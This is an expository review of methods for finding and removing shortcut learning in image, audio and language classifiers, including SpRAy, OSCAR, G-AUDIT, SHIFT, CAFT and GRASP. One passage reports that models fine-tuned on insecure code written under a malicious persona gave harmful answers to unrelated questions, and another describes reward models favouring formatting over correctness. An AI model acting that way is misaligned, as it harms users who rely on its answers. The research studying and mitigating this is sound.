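In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people, using 990 scans of each. Software had first removed the skull from the images, a routine step in brain research. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the brain outline that this step leaves. To test whether the tissue inside the outline mattered, the researchers converted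 the scans to pure black and white, which removes the texture but keeps the shape, and trained new networks on them. Accuracy was 78 to 82%, compared with 82% for the ordinary scans.

Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the outline acts as a shortcut. But Alzheimer's disease also shrinks the brain, and the black-and-white images still show that shrinkage. The outline reflects both the software and the disease, and this edit doesn't separate them. The researchers also trained a new network for each kind of image, so the result is better evidence of what a network can achieve without texture than of what the original one used. Scans with the skull left in gave only 71%, which fits either explanation, because removing the skull both adds an artificial edge and makes the brain's real shape easier to see.

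Finally, a test of one cue can miss another. Bender and colleagues corrected every scan for the artefacts they knew about, including the broken sensors and much of the noise. A separate network could still identify which machine had taken a scan, with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 when given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. COVID-19 data has the same problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast also differ between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an open collection of chest X-rays, and swapping the markers would not remove those differences.

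Two cues that carry the same information can hide each other. If a model can recognise the hospital from either the marker or the contrast, erasing the marker may leave its answers unchanged, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the marker. Removing both cues at once shows that the model depends on at least one of them, but not how much each contributes. UNMASK removes cues together when several occur in one text, so its figures are upper limits on each cue's effect. When it removed one cue at a time from the online comments, exclamations such as interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. Joint removal also works only for cues that someone has thought of, and UNMASK is limited to those that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes a writer's style or the topic of a text.

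## Sorting explanations across a whole dataset

Someone who reads explanations one at a time will often miss a cue that occurs in few images. Suppose a logo appears in 20 of 1,000 photographs. A random sample of 30 heatmaps has a 54% chance of containing no logo, and a person would need to view about 150 to see it three times. UNMASK avoids this problem by checking thousands of texts, but only for cues that can be expressed in a line of code. For images and sounds, researchers have tried sorting the explanations themselves.

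### Spectral Relevance Analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). If a model classifies two images for the same reason, their heatmaps should look alike. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps so a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of images.

The user first computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image of one class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation. Shrinking the heatmaps makes the comparison faster and more robust. The next step is to build a graph that links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is close to 1 if the two heatmaps are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they differ:

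$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and pairs that are not neighbours get a weight of 0. The weights form a matrix $S$, and a diagonal matrix $D$ holds each heatmap's total weight. Together they give the graph Laplacian, $L=I-D^{-1}S$. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues show which heatmaps belong together.

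In an example with four heatmaps, the first two are similar and joined by a link of weight 1, as are the last two, while a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the second to the third. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four heatmaps, so it does not separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.09, and the signs of its eigenvector, (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), split the heatmaps into the two pairs. With $k$ such eigenvectors, each heatmap becomes a list of $k$ numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means can group the lists. A person then looks at the images in each cluster and judges whether the model used a core feature or a shortcut.

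Delzer and Bender show an easy case, a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros were red and everything else was white. The heatmaps of the zeros fell into two clear clusters, one where the network had relied on the colour and one where it had relied on the shape.

SpRAy became known for a case involving photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. About a fifth of them had a copyright tag in a corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed an older type of classifier, not a neural network, and found four clusters for the class "horse". One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag, with upright photographs in one and wide photographs in the other. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a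 car made the classifier label the picture "horse".

The tag formed two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position. A cue that appears in a different place in each image might not form a cluster. One remedy is to compute the scores at a deeper layer of the network, where they refer more to features than to positions. A computer can still cluster these scores, although people cannot read them as heatmaps. Using a deeper layer also helps with cues that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

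### How reliable the clusters are

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on cues much rarer than a tag on a fifth of the images, in nine settings where they knew which cue to look for. Eight of the settings came from four datasets, each with two versions of 1,000 images. The symmetric version had the same group sizes as the thousand-image example, with two rare groups of ten images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and skewed in the other, which left one rare group of ten. The ninth setting was a medical dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept in its natural proportions.

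SpRAy produced usable group labels in five of the nine settings:

| Dataset | Cue | Images SpRAy put in the rare groups | Share that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Coloured squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast from the hospital | 11 | 82% |
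| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy failed on the asymmetric version of the smiling faces, the symmetric version of the tissue images, and both versions of a task with blond hair as the label and gender as the cue. Even in the tissue setting that counts as usable, it sorted the healthy images poorly. Only 65% to 71% of its labels for them were right, and guessing would get 50% because half of the images came from each hospital.

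Of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy set apart, six (20%) had a bold watermark, compared with ten of the 500 faces in the whole class (2%). A person who looked through those 30 images would see the watermark ten times as often as in a random sample and might well notice it, so the grouping can help someone searching for a cue even at 20%. It is a poor source of labels for retraining a model, though, because four in five would be wrong.

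Most of the work was manual. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand. They also had to try many settings, especially which layer to take the scores from. An intermediate layer worked best for the brightness of the squares, and one of the last two layers worked best for most other cues. The heatmaps' appearance did not reliably indicate how good the clusters would be. Heatmaps of the faces that made sense to a person often led to useless clusters, while poorer-looking heatmaps of the squares often led to good ones.

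Because the researchers knew the cue, they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reached the same results, so five out of nine probably overstates how often SpRAy would reveal an unknown cue of this kind. On the other hand, this cue was hard to find because ten images is a very small group and the watermark was in every face, varying only in strength. A tag that is either present or absent, as on the horses, should be easier to find.

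Some clusters formed around cues that nobody had planted. In the tissue images, SpRAy singled out a few images with a black bar across part of the picture, all from the healthy class. In the blond-hair task, the heatmaps often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for the planted cue. The black bar would be a useful discovery for a developer who wants to know what else is wrong with a dataset. The developer would still need to run the editing test, because the researchers did not check whether the network relied on the bar.

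### Comparing how three models rank image regions

With SpRAy, a person has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, instead start from a named attribute, such as a patient's sex, and ask where in the image a model picks it up. Their method, OSCAR, compares three models: the one under test, a baseline trained for the same task on data in which attribute and label are balanced, and one that predicts the attribute.

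OSCAR divides every image into the same regions, for example the squares of a grid, and ranks the regions of each heatmap by their average score. The median rank of each region across a test set gives one ranking per model. Two rankings can agree for trivial reasons, such as faces always being in the middle of the picture. OSCAR therefore subtracts what the baseline's ranking predicts, by linear regression, from the other two rankings and correlates what is left:

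$$\rho=\frac{\sum_r e^{\text{test}}_r\,e^{\text{attr}}_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r \big(e^{\text{test}}_r\big)^2\;\sum_r \big(e^{\text{attr}}_r\big)^2}}$$

Here $e^{\text{test}}_r$ and $e^{\text{attr}}_r$ are the leftovers for region $r$ in the tested model and the attribute model. Suppose the chin ranks 40th for the baseline but 5th for both the tested model and a gender predictor. Both leftovers are then large and have the same sign, so the chin raises the correlation. A map of these contributions shows where the shortcut probably lies.

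Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions, and the map highlighted the lower part of the face. The correlation was 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as the cue, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When the researchers raised the share of counterexamples in the training data to 40%, the correlation fell, as it should, to around zero on the X-rays and below zero on the faces.

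A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from a network's internal features. This test did not distinguish the networks, because the classifier recovered gender about equally well from the most biased face network (AUC 0.982) and the balanced one (AUC 0.972). A network can evidently represent gender without using it to classify hair colour.

To check the maps, the researchers weakened the network's features in regions that the maps tied to gender and strengthened them in regions tied to the task. On the faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75% in one network and from 17% to 38% in another. When they shifted the maps to the wrong places, the first network stayed at 21% on average. On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy changed little, from 26% to 30% in one network and from 35% to 33% in the other. The signs of a patient's sex may be spread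 over the whole X-ray, and fluid does not always collect in the same place, so there may be no particular region to weaken.

OSCAR's users need to have thought of the attribute and recorded it for their images, and the images have to line up so that a region means the same thing in each. The balanced baseline for the X-rays took 2,500 images from every group. A team with that many counterexamples could measure worst-group accuracy instead, which had already exposed the shortcut in these networks, so OSCAR mainly adds the shortcut's location in the image. Its test also probably overstates significance, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse grid and enlarges it, so neighbouring regions have nearly the same score.

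### Tracing an error back to training images

A heatmap of a misclassified image can fail to show why the model was wrong if the cause is a cue missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows, using training images of sheep with a red square added in the corner. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep.

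Their method combines training-data attribution with feature attribution. It first scores every training example $z$ by whether a training step on it would also help with the test example:

$$S(z,z_{\text{test}})=\cos\!\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(z)\big)$$

If the two gradients point the same way, the score is positive and training on $z$ lowers the error on the test example; if they point in opposite directions, training on $z$ raises it. The method then takes the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap of the parts that matter for this test image. Bacha and George also tried influence functions for the first step, but these tended to pick out atypical images that had little to do with the test image.

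For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps highlighted the square. Another network made a more ordinary error and misclassified a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other showed both a dog and a sheep, and its heatmap highlighted the dog.

A larger test used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars. The researchers put a coloured patch on some of the training pictures of dogs, raising the share from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and trained a network at each step. They then added the patch to pictures of ships and, for each one, looked at the ten training images that most harmed the network's prediction. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mistook more of the patched ships for dogs, and a larger share of the highlighted pixels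 in the harmful images lay inside the patch.

This confirms that the heatmaps follow a network's growing reliance on the patch. But the patched ships contain the cue, so an ordinary heatmap of the test image might have shown it too. The method should be most useful when a missing cue causes the error, and the evidence for that case is the sheep example. The method also works on one error at a time. A user has to pick a mistake, look at its most influential images and notice what they share, which is again easier with a bright red square than with a slight difference in contrast.

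### Describing the explanations in words

Heatmaps for sound are hard to cluster because the same noise can occur at any moment in a recording. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) turns explanations into text and looks for words that recur.

Their system divides a recording into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It uses these changes to estimate how much each piece matters, then keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, describe what remains. The system does this for 30 recordings per class. A language model then condenses each audio model's descriptions into five concepts that recur within the class and are absent from other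 classes. The system keeps a concept only if it came from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio models.

For the test, the researchers paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs with it in real recordings. They trained one classifier on recordings where the target always came with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion. To check whether the first classifier had learned a shortcut, they compared its recall on test recordings with and without the companion. Recall here is the average of the share of target recordings the classifier recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected.

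| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concept that matches the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" (5 of 6 models) |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male Speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous Sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

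The first four classifiers had learned the shortcut, and the system clearly named three of the four companions. It described the wind only as "Continuous Sound", which the researchers scored as a miss, although a person who listened to the recordings could probably work out what the label meant. One of the six audio models identified the wind, but the system discarded its answer because three models had to agree. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the system did not mention a clock. The system also named no companion for any of the five classifiers trained without companions, so the researchers counted no false alarms.

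For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the system also listed "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise", which a user who did not know the right answer would have had to investigate. Crowd noise was present, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels, and it might be another shortcut. The "Explosion" label probably came from applause that the audio models misidentified, and "Beep" may have come from music that the silencing had cut short.

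The paper also does not show how much of the result comes from the explanations. Every recording of applause in the biased set contained laughter, so a description of almost any part of one might mention laughter, whether or not the classifier relied on it. Only the dog and clock pair is evidence against this, and a ticking clock is easy to overlook. Running the system on randomly chosen pieces of the recordings would show how much the explanations contribute, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also does not test rare cues, which a person reading explanations one by one is most likely to miss.

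### Auditing the dataset before explaining a model

Some spurious correlations are visible in a dataset's records before anyone trains a classifier for the task. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each recorded attribute $A$, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, it measures two things. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label $Y$:

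$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example with a thousand images, the two classes are equally common, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. Knowing whether an image has the watermark reduces the uncertainty to 0.14 bits, so the utility is 0.86 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for chance.

*Detectability* is how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. An attribute that predicts the label is harmless if it leaves no trace in the image. When the label affects how the image looks, as a disease does, G-AUDIT trains a separate network within each class. Otherwise a network could recognise class B and guess that the watermark is present, so the watermark would seem detectable even if it were invisible.

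Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the size of the image stand out on both measures. They probably reflect which clinic or camera a photograph came from. The networks could detect the original size even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. Skin colour was moderately detectable but unrelated to the label in this collection, so using it would not have made a model more accurate.

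A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret by itself, and the scale differs between datasets. The researchers therefore added an artificial mark with the same utility to the images, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong class. Its AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and the test reversed the correlation completely.

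In two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In intensive care records, with death as the label, the most detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading and the use of drugs such as dopamine. A missing reading may reflect a hospital's habits, but a patient who needs dopamine may simply be very ill. G-AUDIT cannot distinguish a core feature from a spurious one, so someone who knows the field has to decide.

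The audit has to run only once for each dataset and task, and it can warn a team while there is still time to collect different data. It does not establish that any model uses the attribute, and in the UNMASK tests the strength of a cue's link to the label was a poor predictor of whether models used the cue. However, results from hundreds of trained models showed that *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for medical images, reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased models.

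The larger limitation is that someone must have recorded the attribute. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) describes a model trained on images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's images often included a ruler for measuring tumours. G-AUDIT could flag the camera from the image sizes, but it would miss the ruler unless someone had noted which images contained one. SpRAy might find the ruler, as it found the copyright tag in the horse images. It would probably have more trouble with the camera, which affects image quality across the whole picture rather than in one area that a heatmap could highlight.

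## Finding shortcuts in the internal features of language models

Scoring words one at a time is a poor way to find cues that are spread across a whole text. Suppose a classifier favours long answers. Deleting one word from a 200-word answer shortens it by only half a percent, so occlusion gives every word about the same tiny score. Or suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their gender. A biography of a woman may contain "she" six times, "her" four times and a woman's first name. Deleting any one of these words barely changes the prediction because the rest still reveal her gender, so each word scores near zero even though the classifier relied on gender.

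Scoring larger units helps a little. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that can score phrases or whole sentences, partly because changing a single token (a word or piece of a word) often produces unnatural text. *More Than Words* (2021) explains that users can add up the token scores in each sentence when they use integrated gradients or Shapley values. But a high score for "She joined the ward in 2009" does not show whether the classifier responded to the pronoun, the ward or the plain style. Single tokens can be even harder to interpret. For one of the sample film reviews in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), integrated gradients gave the highest score to "ere". UNMASK can test for length, but a test for tone is hard to write in a line of code.

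The alternative is to look for the cue inside the model, which may represent "this text is about a woman" similarly wherever the text implies it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a list of activations. A single number in that list, a neuron, usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

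$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}+f_1\mathbf{v}_1+f_2\mathbf{v}_2+\dots+\mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\mathbf{e}$ is the error, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the other terms leave out. Researchers call the directions "features", whether or not they are core features of a task. At the word "ward" in a nurse's biography, the sum might consist mainly of a "nursing" feature with strength 3 and a "female subject" feature with strength 2.

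Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the model had activations at that point. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. The error term still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, and a shortcut hidden there would not appear in any list of features.

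The autoencoder's features come without labels, so someone has to label them afterwards by reading the texts in which each feature is most active and checking which tokens become more or less likely when it is switched off. One feature in Pythia-70M was active on words about women in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN". Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. Among those that mattered most to a classifier of biographies, features averaged 81.5 and neurons averaged 36.0.

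Language models can also label features, but they make mistakes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

To find out which features a classifier uses, one could switch off each in turn and record the change in some output $m$, such as the classifier's score for "nurse". With tens of thousands of features that takes too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the change from the feature's activation and gradient:

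$$m(\mathbf{x}\mid f_i=0)-m(\mathbf{x})\;\approx\;-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

If a feature has strength 2 and the gradient is 0.6, switching it off should lower the score by about 1.2. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features. In the early layers the estimated effect was often too small, so the researchers used a ten-step version of integrated gradients. They then added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a text and averaged the totals across texts, so a "female subject" feature gets a single score however many pronouns it responds to.

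### SHIFT: letting a person switch off irrelevant features

Marks and colleagues used these estimates in a method called SHIFT, which removes a shortcut without a single counterexample. They tested it on short professional biographies with the profession as the label:

1. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifier was a linear model that read Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the text.
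2. They listed the features with a large estimated effect on the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
3. They read the texts that activated each feature most and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession.
4. They set those 55 features to zero whenever the model ran.
5. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still switched off.

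They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. "Gender accuracy" is how often a classifier answers "professor" for men and "nurse" for women. A classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
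| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used the label of a male nurse or a female professor. The keyword method is the only other method in the table that needs no balanced data. It classifies each biography only by its similarity to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the two rows with 55 units switched off, the researchers used balanced data to find the units that most affected gender predictions, which gave these methods an advantage over SHIFT. Switching off neurons still did much worse than SHIFT. Switching off features matched SHIFT on average but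 not in the worst group, perhaps because a person choosing features for SHIFT keeps those that carry information about both gender and profession.

The paper presents SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody knows about in advance, but the experiment does not test this. The people who judged the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of features. The experiment also covered only one small model and two professions.

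The table omits an obvious alternative for someone who suspects gender, which is to compute a concept activation vector from ordinary texts about men and women and remove that single direction. This might not be enough, judging by a test on image models in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026). On a blond-hair task, removing one direction scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement, while training the classifier on counterfactual examples scored 70.6. The paper attributes this to large models spreading a concept over several redundant directions. Switching off 55 features probably removes more of these directions.

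Later work has tried to reduce the effort the procedure takes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sparse linear classifier directly on the autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, so the features it uses are those with large weights. A person still picks out the ones related to gender. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model for that step. The paper's task is to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and every training patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain. The language model receives a row of X-rays with the areas that activate a feature highlighted, and rates the feature from 0 (clearly core) to 10 (clearly spurious).

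### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes earlier. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset. The developer first looks for directions in the model's activations that stand for an unwanted concept. Candidates come either from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. During fine-tuning, the method removes each chosen direction $\mathbf{v}$, scaled to length 1, from the activations $\mathbf{h}$:

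$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The model then cannot lower its training error by relying on that direction, so it has to learn the task some other way.

The main test in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write such code also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper treats this as a shortcut. The example code came from a model instructed to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code presented as teaching material did not produce harmful answers elsewhere, which supports this explanation.

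Their paper compares CAFT's published results on a coding model of 32 billion parameters with GRASP, a method of their own:

| Fine-tuning method | Harmful answers to general questions | Flawed code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

A high figure in the last column is good, because the task is to write flawed code. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 39.9%. CAFT removed most of the harmful answers but also made the model somewhat worse at the task, and the autoencoder features removed far fewer harmful answers than the principal components did. The middle column leaves out incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues counted those too, ordinary fine-tuning produced 59.1% harmful answers and GRASP still produced none.

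GRASP needs nobody to label a direction. It starts with an ordinary fine-tune and looks at the total change in each weight matrix, which is roughly a sum over the training examples:

$$\Delta W\;\propto\;\sum_i\big(\alpha_i\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}+T_i\big)$$

The persona pushes the weights in the same direction $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$ in every example, with a strength $\alpha_i$ that varies. The task pushes them in many directions $T_i$, because one example involves a database attack and another a hard-coded password. The persona's push therefore adds up to the largest single component of $\Delta W$, which a standard decomposition of the matrix can extract. GRASP then discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again, this time subtracting from every gradient $g$ the part that lies along that component:

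$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}\rangle\,\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^{\top}$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along the direction but does not learn to rely on it more. If the task were simple and uniform, the largest component might represent the task itself, and GRASP would block that instead of a shortcut, so someone should inspect the direction before blocking it.

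Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried their gradient method with a direction computed from labelled answers. Harmful answers made up 0.6% of the total after one pass through the data and 3.3% after a second. They think the model had learned to encode the persona in other directions.

The most realistic test of GRASP used 3,407 financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning on these raised a small model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose to only 0.397. Removing the direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, helped less, and the probability rose to 0.459. However, fine-tuning made the content of the financial answers worse, even with GRASP. It scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

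### Whether simpler probes do as well

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better when trained on autoencoder features instead. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. They compared the autoencoder probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

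Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on test data. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered performance on average. It gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or when one class was rare. Autoencoder probes also did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study had found that autoencoder probes had a small advantage when probes used the whole text instead of only its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this at first, when autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, but that share fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that also used the whole text.

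The features also worked poorly on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried a method similar to SHIFT, in which a language model ranked eight features by relevance and the researchers dropped the lowest. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three datasets, far less than the AUC had fallen. Most of the loss came from relevant features that stopped working. Removing irrelevant features could help much more in SHIFT's experiment because the training data there contained a perfect shortcut.

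Autoencoders look more useful for finding flaws in datasets than the average results suggest. In one dataset, a probe has to distinguish human writing from text by ChatGPT. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. Inspection of the data showed that the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. CoLA is a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Another feature was active on many of its ungrammatical sentences that were wrongly labelled "grammatical". Three language models then judged 1,000 of the CoLA sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

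Logistic regression could have revealed both flaws. The probe for ChatGPT's writing was most active on punctuation when run over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and the CoLA probe disagreed with many of the same wrong labels. But the researchers noticed both flaws in autoencoder features and only then checked whether logistic regression would show them. A probe combines everything it uses into one score, while an autoencoder provides separate features, often with published labels. That makes autoencoders convenient for a first look at a dataset, though a probe takes less compute to train and may be enough.

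Choosing a good autoencoder is difficult. A common quality test, modelled on SHIFT, trains deliberately biased probes, switches off the features most associated with the cue and measures how much of the bias disappears. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that with 500 features switched off, the score fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, as though training made it worse. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were switched off. The score is therefore a poor guide to which autoencoder would help with another shortcut, though this doesn't undermine the biography result, where a person chose the features. Of the tests Chanin audited, probing on the 113 datasets was the most reliable.

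### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model scores the answers of a language model, and developers use the scores to train that language model. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If $r(y)$ is its score for answer $y$, it predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If the answers people preferred were often longer or better formatted, the reward model can learn to reward length and formatting. A language model trained on its scores then learns to write answers with those features.

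In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind a reward model's preference for formatting. They had a language model write 500 answers with headings, bold text and lists, along with copies that had the same words but no formatting. They measured how much more active each autoencoder feature was on the formatted version, chose the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences, and switched them off while the reward model ran. Most of the leading candidates were in the first few layers, and the published labels of the top ones matched formatting marks such as the asterisks around bold text.

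They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers with three levels of difficulty. In "easy" pairs the right answer has the better formatting, in "normal" pairs the formatting is the same, and in "hard" pairs the wrong answer has the better formatting. Averaged over the six models, the accuracies were:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
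| Ten features off | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average difference subtracted from activations | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

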